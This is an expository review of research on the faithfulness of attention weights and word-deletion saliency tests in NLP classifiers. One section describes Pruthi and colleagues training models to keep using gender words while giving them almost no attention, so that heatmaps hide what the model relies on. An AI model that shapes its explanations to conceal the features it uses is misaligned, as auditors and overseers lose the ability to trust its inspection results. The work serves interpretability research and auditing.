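Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights among each text's positions 100 times, left the values unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, "waste" had a high weight and the probability of "positive" was 0.01. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. All the datasets contained texts for which shuffling changed the output little, including some where a single word had a very large weight. The main exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as showing diabetes, for which shuffling changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those notes were strong evidence of the disease, so the output depended on those words having high weights.

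In their last experiment, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical sets of weights to a maximum of about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different positions. The swap in the two-position example would count as a success, since its divergence is 0.37 and it changes the output by only 0.009. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum divergence. In the review that called the film a waste of time, the new weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01.

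Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, so a heatmap that highlights either is misleading. This conclusion goes further than their result. The experiment shows that the output didn't depend on the weight being on "waste", which refutes the view that the heatmap shows which weights were necessary. The word "waste" may still have mattered, because the network had processed the whole review before computing the weights, so the value at "was" could carry information about "waste".

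### Removing the positions with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter. They left open how those inputs relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

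Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp with five or ten possible ratings. Some of the models had one attention layer over words, and others also had one over sentences. In the models with both layers, they changed only the weights on sentences.

Removing the position with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random position did. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But the difference in effect was often near zero even when the weights differed by 0.4, and in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the model's decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, because the models usually assigned weights to ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that several sentences often supported the same label.

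They then removed positions one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, a ranking by gradient (how fast the probability of the model's decision rises as a position's weight rises), and a ranking by gradient multiplied by weight.

An invented example shows why ranking positions by gradient can do better than ranking them by attention weight. Three positions have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 0.2, 2 and −1, and the label is positive if the weighted average is above zero. The average is 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5. Removing the position with the highest weight rescales the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and raises the average to 0.8. Removing the second position instead lowers the average to about −0.14, which reverses the label. Reversing the label therefore takes two removals in order of attention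 weight but only one in order of gradient, because the gradient depends on the values.

In every model with an encoder (a stage that mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer), the gradient ranking reversed the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking still usually reversed the decision sooner than a random order. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention predicts importance noisily and is not a safe guide to the reasons for a decision.

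Their comparison of encoders suggests that this happens because a recurrent encoder spreads information from a few words over many positions, so removing one position loses little. With a recurrent encoder, they often had to remove a very large share of the positions before the decision changed. Decisions changed much sooner with an encoder that used only two neighbours on each side, and sooner still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the high agreement in Jain and Wallace's averaging model.

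If attention weights are unfaithful because the value at each position mixes in information from other words, keeping each value closer to its own word should make the weights more faithful. Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and co-authors trained recurrent networks to make the values at different positions more distinct, and found that the resulting attention weights were more faithful and more plausible.

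### Does the model need attention at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace with four tests, using the same two-label classification tasks and kind of recurrent network. In the simplest, they trained a model whose attention weights were always equal. Equal weights reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for types of anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB reviews. On the other three tasks, it fell by less than 0.01. They set aside the two news tasks, arguing that attention can't be an explanation where a model doesn't need it.

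But showing that a model can learn a task without attention doesn't show that a model trained with attention ignores its weights. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested these separately by making the weights equal either throughout training and testing or only in testing, after ordinary training. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points or, for translation, the change in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

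| Task | Score with learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translating image captions (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

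On IMDB, a model trained without learned attention weights was nearly as accurate as one trained with them, but a model trained with them lost 6.3 points when they were removed. That model therefore depended on its learned weights to some extent, even though the task didn't require them. Some of the loss may be because the model's last step received averages unlike those in training.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested how much the weights vary with the random starting point, training the same model eight times. The weights were similar each time for short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but they varied widely for hospital notes on patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found for such notes less remarkable.

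Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights were useful to another model. They trained a simpler network that processed each word without its context, then averaged the results using weights supplied from outside the network. The table gives this simpler network's F1 scores. The trained adversary is a recurrent network that they trained to have unusual attention weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDB reviews |
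|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the ordinary recurrent network were more useful to the simpler network than the weights it learned for itself, so they must contain information about which words matter for the task. But weights can be useful to a second model without showing how the recurrent network reached its own output, which is what faithfulness concerns. The recurrent network had also read the whole text before it set the weights, so they could pass on part of its conclusion, much as a selecting program can signal a label through its choice of words.

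### Training a model to have different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had found new weights for each text separately, without finding any model that would produce them. To build the adversary, they trained a whole network to imitate the original one's outputs with different attention weights. Its cost for each text was

cost = difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention weights

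A larger λ rewards the network more for using different attention weights. They measured differences between outputs with the total variation distance, as Jain and Wallace had, and differences between weights with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A model can be trained to produce nearly the same outputs as the original while using different attention weights. On IMDB, one such model's weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original weights, but its outputs differed by only 0.014 on average, and its F1 of 0.906 was as good as the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that the trained adversaries' weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. For a review that began "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's search had put all the weight on one word, while the trained adversary kept several words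 above 0.1.

Their full results are less reassuring for defenders of attention. Another IMDB model reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905. On SST, the weights could differ almost without limit with little loss of performance. Accuracy fell sharply only on diabetes, to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. The adversaries' weights worked poorly in the simpler network, except on anaemia, but an adversary could still perform well with its own weights.

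An adversarial model that makes the same predictions with different attention weights may not be evidence against attention as an explanation. Bibal and colleagues report Jacovi and Goldberg's view that Wiegreffe and Pinter's critique belongs with tests based on the model assumption, the assumption that models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. But models with the same predictions can reason differently, so each set of weights may accurately reflect its own model's reasoning.

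Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They argue that if explaining an output means giving a plausible account of it, a second account doesn't make the first one false. If it means showing that high weights on certain words led the model to its prediction, they accept that Jain and Wallace's question is a good one. They also accept that their own adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account.

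### When the model reads two texts

The losses in Vashishth and colleagues' table are small for reviews and very large for tasks with a second text. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this difference to how the models compute the weights. In a review classifier, the weight on a position depends only on that review and on fixed parameters, so attention acts as a gate that lets more or less of each value through. When there are two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other. They conclude that attention weights reflect a model's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in tasks with one.

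The argument about gates doesn't support the second half of that conclusion. A gate can affect an output, and someone may want to know how much it lets through.

In the models for pairs of texts, the last step receives only a weighted average of the values from one text. For SNLI this is the first sentence, so the second sentence affects the output only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the second sentence from the computation. Accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, roughly what guessing among three labels would give. This is strong evidence that the weights affected the output, but weaker evidence that the highlighted words were the reason for it, because removing the second sentence would have hurt accuracy just as much if it had reached the output some other way.

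Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. When the experimenters shuffled the weights, people usually said no for both kinds of task. In 74.5% of all shuffled cases, the review classifier was right even though people judged those words irrelevant. The figure was 14.5% for a model answering simple questions about short stories. So shuffling the review classifier's weights made them look meaningless to people but hardly changed its output.

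When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT, a transformer, performance fell substantially, even on tasks with a single text as input. In a transformer, attention computes new values for each position by drawing on the others, and later layers build on the result. Jain and Wallace's findings about reviews therefore don't carry over to transformers. But a large effect from shuffling whole layers doesn't show that a heatmap of any one head is correct.

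### Hiding a word that the model still uses

If a word has almost no attention weight, people may infer that the model ignored it. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that this inference is unsafe. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training cost:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention weight on forbidden words)

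With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.6 for a total weight of 0.99 on the forbidden words, 0.69 for a total of 0.5, and almost zero for a total of 0.001. The penalty doesn't stop the model from using the words, so training can reduce the penalty just by moving the weight elsewhere.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data so that gender would help predict the profession. An ordinary recurrent network with attention was 96.4% accurate and placed 50.3% of its attention on gender words. When training penalised attention to those words, accuracy stayed at 96.4% and their share of attention fell to 0.08%. A network trained without gender words was only 93.3% accurate, which suggests that the penalised network was still using them.

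In a second, clearer example, Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as female or male solely by their pronouns. Without the pronouns, a recurrent network classified 63.3% correctly. With the pronouns and the penalty, it classified 100% correctly while giving the pronouns less than a millionth of one per cent of its attention.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that, in the recurrent network, information from a pronoun had moved to neighbouring positions before the attention step. When they set the remaining weights on pronouns to zero, the network still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A simpler network that could not move information between positions fell to about 50% under the same test. It had learned to give pronouns very large values to make up for their small weights. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a value of 200 contributes as much to the average as a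 weight of 1 on a value of 2.

The method failed for the smaller models on one task, in which Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence to each film review and trained the models not to attend to the review itself. The recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. BERT, a larger model, stayed above 90% even though every one of its attention heads gave the review almost no weight.

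Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each of three models for the surgeon task. They said that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the predictions from the model trained with the penalty. For trustworthiness, they rated the ordinary model's highlighting 3.00 out of 4 and the penalty-trained model's 2.67. The third model, trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, also hid the influence of gender, but its highlighting scored only 1.00 because it usually concentrated on a single uninformative word.

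This is a small study, and few developers train a model to hide what it uses. But the study does show that an attention heatmap can't establish that a model ignored a word. An auditor who wants to know has to change the word or otherwise test its influence.

### An argument that attention cannot explain causally

Grimsley and colleagues based their case against causal explanations of deep networks on the experiments of 2019. For attention, the argument has four steps:

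1. A causal explanation must show how the outcome would change under interventions.
2. An intervention counts only if it is surgical, which requires holding the other relevant variables constant.
3. Attention weights depend on the layers before them, so nobody can change them surgically.
4. Attention weights therefore cannot causally explain a model's output.

The first step is Woodward's account, which many who want causal explanations would accept. The next two steps are the problem. Grimsley and colleagues illustrate the second step with a diagram in which a variable D affects a variable H only through intermediate variables. Changing D can't change H if all the intermediate variables are held constant, so they conclude that the relationship between D and H is not amenable to surgical intervention.

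Woodward's own definition, in his book *Making Things Happen*, makes no such demand. In simplified form, an intervention on X to test its effect on Y has to meet four conditions:

- It causes X to take its new value.
- While it is in force, X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- It can affect Y only by way of X.
- It is not correlated with other causes of Y that act by routes bypassing X.

None of these conditions requires variables between X and Y to stay fixed, and under the third, the effect is expected to pass through them. Holding them fixed tests only for a direct effect, but Woodward also recognises total causes, which may act through other variables. A review of his book, *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, gives the example of a neuron that is a total cause of another neuron's firing without being a direct cause of it. If every cause had to be direct, we couldn't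 explain why a lamp came on by saying that someone pressed the switch, because the switch affects the lamp through the current.

The third step of the argument also fails, because overwriting attention weights in a program meets all four conditions. The earlier layers influence both the weights and the values, so they are confounders when a researcher only observes the model. Overwriting removes this confounding because the researcher sets the weights, which then no longer depend on the earlier layers. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the values stayed the same, and the new weights could affect the output only through the weighted average.

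Grimsley and colleagues add that changing selected attention weights doesn't change the output smoothly, especially when the output is a label. But a surgical intervention doesn't have to produce smooth changes, and the probabilities that determine the label do change smoothly with the weights in the models that Jain and Wallace tested.

The one real restriction on changing attention weights is that they must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering at least one other. The effect of lowering the weight on "waste" therefore depends on where that weight goes. Serrano and Smith spread it over the remaining positions in proportion to their weights, while Jain and Wallace searched for the redistribution that affected the output least. A researcher can treat the whole set of weights as the variable and report the effect of replacing one set with another, but she can't report the effect of changing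 a single weight without saying what happened to the rest.

Attention can be part of a causal explanation, and changing the weights can test whether it is in a given case. The output depended on the weights for the notes labelled as showing diabetes, but hardly did for many film reviews. Because the method can give either result, it works as a causal test. When changing the weights doesn't affect the output, that is evidence against a particular causal claim, but other causal claims about attention could still be true.

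### Whether training would have produced the altered weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the parameters that compute the attention weights were trained together with the rest of the model, and that replacing the weights breaks this connection. This differs from Grimsley and colleagues' point about surgery, because it would remain an objection even if everyone agreed that overwriting weights is surgical. Grimsley and colleagues nevertheless believe that Wiegreffe and Pinter had already made the point about surgery implicitly. According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and co-authors later put the objection about training more strongly, saying that a model with altered weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

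Whether the objection succeeds depends on what someone wants to learn. If the question is whether this model's output on this review depended on where the weight was, overwriting the weights can answer it. Retraining can't, because a retrained model has new parameters and different values. We can learn little from the IMDB model trained to work with equal weights about the model that lost 6.3 points when its own weights were overwritten.

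Overwriting a model's attention weights can't show whether ordinary training could have produced the same predictions with quite different weights. To find out, a researcher has to train more models, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did from eight starting points. The answer matters to anyone who wants to treat attention as evidence about the task, such as which words in hospital notes indicate diabetes.

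The objection does defeat one of Jain and Wallace's claims, that the weights found by their search are equally plausible explanations of the output. A heatmap is meant to show what the model did, and the model never produced those weights. Pruthi and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that nobody would have relied on such weights as an explanation. Their own method avoids the problem because the trained model itself computes the misleading weights.

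Altered weights may also produce a weighted average unlike those the model's last step normally receives, in which case the output tells us little about how the model normally works. This is a bigger problem when the output changes than when it stays the same. If a model gives the same answer with very different weights, its answer did not depend on the original weights, even if the new ones are unusual.

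### Attention heads in current models

The classifiers in these experiments mostly had one attention layer, and its weights were close to the output. A large transformer has hundreds of heads or more, and researchers who want causal evidence about them now usually change a whole head's contribution. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe this as a move from looking at attention patterns to testing causes.

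In a 2025 study, Basile and co-authors looked for the words whose directions in a model's internal values best accounted for what each attention head produced. In Mistral-7B, an open language model, they found heads that specialised in politics, nationality, time or numbers. They then multiplied the contributions of chosen heads by a constant. When they multiplied the contributions of colour heads by −1 in a model that describes images, the model left colours out of its descriptions. Multiplying them by 5 filled the descriptions with colour words.

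Two of their results are especially good evidence that attention heads play a causal role. Switching off heads associated with countries reduced accuracy on geography questions but not on other kinds, a pattern that general damage to the model would not explain. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic outputs by 34% to 51%, depending on the benchmark, and worked much better than suppressing randomly chosen heads.

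Kadem and Zheng also list reasons for caution. Setting a head's contribution to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and replacing the contribution with its average over many texts only partly solves this. One head may do several jobs, so switching it off can show that it matters without showing which job matters. Other heads may take over when one is removed, which makes it look less important than it is. In a model with thousands of heads, testing each one takes thousands of runs.

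Such experiments show that causal explanation is possible in deep networks, but they don't show that an attention heatmap explains the output. A head's contribution depends on its values as well as its attention weights, and multiplying that contribution by −1 has an effect that changing the weights generally can't reproduce, since weights are never negative. A head can therefore have a large effect on toxic language even if we can learn nothing about why from the words it weights most heavily. To test the weights in a current model, a researcher has to overwrite them while leaving that head's values unchanged, then check whether the output she wants to explain has changed.

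## Whether deleting words is a fair test of saliency

Input words are easier to change than attention weights, because anyone who can run a model can give it a different text. The usual test of a saliency method relies on this. A researcher removes the words the method ranks highest and records how far the probability of the original label falls, as in ERASER's comprehensiveness score. If it falls much more than when random words are removed, the method seems to have found words that matter.

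Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Without "superb", the sentence "The acting was superb but the plot made no sense" becomes "The acting was but the plot made no sense". If a sentiment classifier then gives a lower probability of "positive", the loss of the praise may be the reason. But the shortened sentence is probably out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data, so the broken grammar may also have affected the prediction.

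Some deletions don't cause this problem. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which is an ordinary thing to write. The problem gets worse as researchers delete more words, and they often delete half the text.

### Questions reduced to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used gradients to estimate which word mattered least to a model's answer. They deleted that word and repeated the process as long as the answer stayed the same, then looked at the words that were left. They used three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, so the model always had the full paragraph, picture or first sentence.

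One paragraph described how Nikola Tesla took $100,000 from John Jacob Astor for a lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with 0.78 confidence. When the program cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with 0.91 confidence. The shortened texts averaged 2.3 words for each of the two question tasks and 1.5 for the sentence task.

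People couldn't answer correctly from the shortened text as the model could. For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples the model had got right and gave the full versions to one group of people and the shortened versions to another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or the F1 score (out of 100) for paragraphs.

| Task | Full text | Shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
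| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pairs: the second follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs: neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs: the second contradicts the first | 76.2 | 60.6 |

By the sufficiency test, "did" is an excellent rationale for the model's answer about Tesla, although it does not explain why the model gave that answer. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence on inputs unlike its training data. In another example, a paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Removing "Broncos" hardly changed the model's confidence, even though the question then had no single answer. Feng and colleagues say that the low deletion score for "Broncos" accurately reflects a flaw in the model.

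Their results also show a problem with removing many words at once. In one question, "advertisement" had the highest deletion score, but after the program deleted a single unimportant word, it had the lowest. A ranking computed on the whole text may therefore be wrong for the text that remains after several deletions.

### Training new models on damaged inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the problem by training on damaged inputs. Their procedure for image classifiers, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses a saliency method to score the pixels of every image, replaces the highest-scoring share with the average colour in both the training and the test images, and trains new classifiers from scratch on the result. If the saliency method has found the informative pixels, the new classifiers should do badly.

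An ordinary classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, so the original classifier must have failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

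Three common methods did no better under ROAR than choosing pixels at random, though all three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. They included plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

ROAR tests a retrained model, not the one that the saliency scores describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the scores of retrained models mainly indicate the key features of a dataset.

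An experiment that Hooker and colleagues present in ROAR's favour supports this objection. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone, which they take to be the correct result.

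But all 16 features shared a source of noise. A linear model fitted to such data will generally give weight to the uninformative features, because it can use them to subtract the noise from the informative ones. The original model therefore depended on the uninformative features, and removing them lowered its accuracy. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features. ROAR's result correctly showed that the removed features were not needed to predict the label, but it wrongly implied that the original model did not depend on them.

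*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; new version at a 2026 workshop) shows that a saliency map can improve its ROAR score by losing information about the model. Suppose an input consists of two coin flips and the label is the result of the first. A saliency method ranks the first flip highest for some models and the second flip highest for others. Replacing its output with a fixed ranking that always puts the first flip on top removes all information about the model. Yet the fixed ranking gets the best possible ROAR score, because retrained models can only guess the label once the first flip is removed.

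The same thing happened with real images. When half of each image in a set of bird photographs was removed, retrained classifiers were 71.0% accurate if the missing half was scattered random pixels and 28.2% accurate if it was one random rectangle, although neither choice depends on a model. Maps that mark solid patches for removal therefore seem to score better on ROAR. Blurring a map produces such patches and can't add information about the model, but one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. These numbers may not carry over to text, because neighbouring words don't repeat each other as neighbouring pixels do, but the argument about the coin flips still applies.

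### What is wrong with a hole

Hooker and colleagues worried that without retraining nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to this framing in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence falls, it clearly falls because someone replaced the words. Asking what the output would have been if such inputs had been normal means asking about another model with different training data.

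Their own objection is that people misinterpret the result, expecting a saliency score to reflect what the model learned from data about the words. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then scores each word by replacing it with a mask symbol (a special token that stands for a missing word). Every score depends on the classifier's output for the mask symbol. Because that symbol never occurred in training, the output depends largely on accidents such as the parameters' random starting values. Two developers could train the same classifier on the same dictionary and get different scores.

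This is a better objection because it is compatible with deletion measuring a causal effect. On this view, the effect is partly due to things nobody was asking about. The objection also implies that deletion is fair for some purposes. If a developer wants to know how a model will respond to broken or truncated messages from users, she should test strange input like this.

### Training a model to expect missing words

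Hase and colleagues recommend training the model itself on texts with words missing. For every training text, they added a copy that kept the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Unlike ROAR, this produces a single model that people can both use and explain. In tests on six datasets with BERT, this training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. When they removed words at random, the models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

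The table shows how this affected the scores of explanation methods on SNLI, a sentence-pair task. The scores are ERASER's sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better), multiplied by 100.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, model trained on gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, model trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
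| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME on the ordinary models but a worse one on the models trained on inputs with missing words. A researcher comparing the two methods would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which kind of model they used.

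Random search tries many sets of words, typically using 1,000 runs, and keeps the one that scores best. It had a better sufficiency score than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, improves several starting sets step by step and did better still. These searches do well partly because an ordinary model's confidence on fragments is so erratic that some fragment will nearly always push it close to 0 or 1. This was harder with the models trained on text with gaps, and random search's comprehensiveness score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 55.8 to 31.6.

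This kind of training also affects how the model responds to missing words. Because the shortened copies keep their labels, training rewards the model for giving each label the probability it has among texts that contain the remaining words. Feng and colleagues also trained models on shortened texts, but rewarded them for being as uncertain as possible about those texts. The models' accuracy on full texts hardly changed, while the average length to which a question about a paragraph could be cut without changing the model's answer rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Both kinds of training address overconfidence, but a deletion test could give different scores for the two resulting models even if they made the same predictions on every complete text.

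Training on texts with missing words can also teach a model to use cues that it doesn't need for complete texts. The invented restaurant classifier, for example, responds only to the food. If its developers train it on reviews with words missing, it will sometimes have to guess the label from a remark about the service. Since restaurants with good service tend to have good food, it will learn to use that remark. The words about service will then look more sufficient than they did before, and they will in fact be more sufficient for the retrained model.

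### Deleting, masking and replacing

Sun groups deleting, masking and replacing words as perturbation methods. All three remove a word, but each leaves different things unchanged. The table uses the word "not" in the review "not bad" as its example.

| Method | What the model receives | What stays the same | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "bad" | The other words and their order, but not the length of the text | What would the output be for the shorter text? |
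| Mask symbol | A blank, then "bad" | The other words and their positions | What would the output be if the model couldn't tell which word was there? |
| Fluent replacement | "very bad", "too bad" and so on | The other words, their positions and usually the grammar | What would the output be if another likely word were there? |

Deleting a word and replacing it can give very different scores. Deleting "not" lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.05, so its deletion score is 0.80. Suppose instead that a language model proposes replacements for "not". Half the time it suggests "very", which also gives 0.05, and half the time it suggests "not" again, which gives 0.85. The average output is 0.45, so the score of "not" is only 0.40. Neither score is wrong, because deletion compares the review with one particular shorter review, while replacement compares it with what people usually write before "bad".

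Replacement can understate a word's importance when the context makes the word easy to predict. After "Los", a language model will nearly always suggest "Angeles", so "Angeles" will get a score close to zero even if the classifier depends on it completely. A mask symbol avoids this problem, but we can use it to answer the question in the table only if the model has learned in training that the symbol stands for an unknown word. Human edits like those in CEBaB instead measure the effect of changing a concept rather than a word.

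Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy, which they treat as a sign of how strange the text is to the model. For ordinary models, accuracy fell least with the mask symbol and with a method that stops the other positions from attending to the removed word. Setting the numbers that represent the word to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol. Averaging over fluent replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural text. But a fluent replacement adds a new meaning, so if a generator turns "a superb film" into "a dreadful film", a good classifier should change its answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of strangeness for this method, and the comparison doesn't show that fluent replacements are out-of-distribution.

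When Hase and colleagues retrained models on text with words removed, the differences between the removal methods they included almost disappeared. They left out fluent replacement because it would have taken too much computing.

### Tests that leave the text alone

Another way to check a saliency method is to change the model. Hooker and colleagues mention sanity checks by Julius Adebayo and co-authors (2018), which randomise a model's parameters or training labels and measure how much the saliency map changes. A model with random parameters has learned nothing, so if a method gives it the same map as the trained model, the map can't be showing what the trained model learned. An edge detector, which Hooker and colleagues used as a control, fails this check because it marks the outlines in a picture without using the model.

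The check doesn't require deleting words from the input, but it can only rule methods out. A method that scrambled the model's parameters and turned them into scores would pass because it would produce a different map for each model, even though the scores wouldn't show which words mattered.

Jasmijn Bastings and co-authors (2022) proposed planting a shortcut in the training data, so the researcher knows in advance what a good explanation should include. For example, she can insert a made-up word into some of the training reviews and label all of those reviews positive. After training, she adds the word to other reviews to confirm that it controls the label, then checks whether the saliency method ranks it first. This is still a causal test, since she intervenes on the text, but the texts she makes resemble the model's training data. Attention weights failed a similar test in Pruthi and colleagues'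 experiment with pronouns.

A planted word is much simpler than most of what a model learns from real text. A method that misses it is unreliable for that model, but one that finds it could still miss how a real classifier combines "not" and "bad".

### A theorem about predicting changes

The out-of-distribution objection concerns how to test saliency scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) asks what people can work out from the scores even if a program calculates them perfectly. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

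- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as a blank text.
- Linearity: if the features don't interact, each feature gets the score it would get if it were considered on its own.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to a blank text. The theorem shows that if the class of possible models is even mildly rich, these scores don't guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at inferring how the model responds to changes. Such a guarantee requires strong assumptions about the training method or the data. The same limit applies to finding which change would lead to a better decision, and to detecting features that a model shouldn't be using.

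A model with one numerical feature shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2, and compare

f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = 2x − 0.75x²

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. Raising the input to 2.2 increases f to 1.1 but lowers g to 0.77. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether a small increase in the input will raise or lower the output. If all possible models were straight lines, the score would be enough to tell, which is why the theorem requires a richer class of models.

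The theorem doesn't make the scores useless for every question. In this example, the score correctly gives the effect of moving the feature back to its baseline, which for a word could mean removing it. That stops being true when words interact. For "not bad", the SHAP score of "not" is the average of its effect when added to a blank text and its effect when added to "bad":

½ × (0.35 − 0.40) + ½ × (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.375

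Deleting "not" from the review lowers the probability by 0.80, more than twice as much. A saliency score is therefore informative about a change only if it is defined in terms of that change or we know something about the shape of the model.

### Building the missing word into the model

In their definition of faithfulness, Madsen and colleagues turn these lessons into two conditions on a chosen family of interventions, such as replacing words with a mask symbol. The first, agreement, requires

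|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where the observed change comes from running the model on the altered input, the predicted change comes from the explanation alone, and ξ is the tolerance. The other condition, validity, is that the model's training included or prepared it for the altered inputs.

Requiring scores to match the effect of an intervention is a substantive test when the intervention changes several words. The deletion scores for the two words in "not bad" are 0.80 and 0.50. Adding them to predict the effect of deleting both words gives a fall in probability of 1.30, which is impossible because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The actual fall is 0.45.

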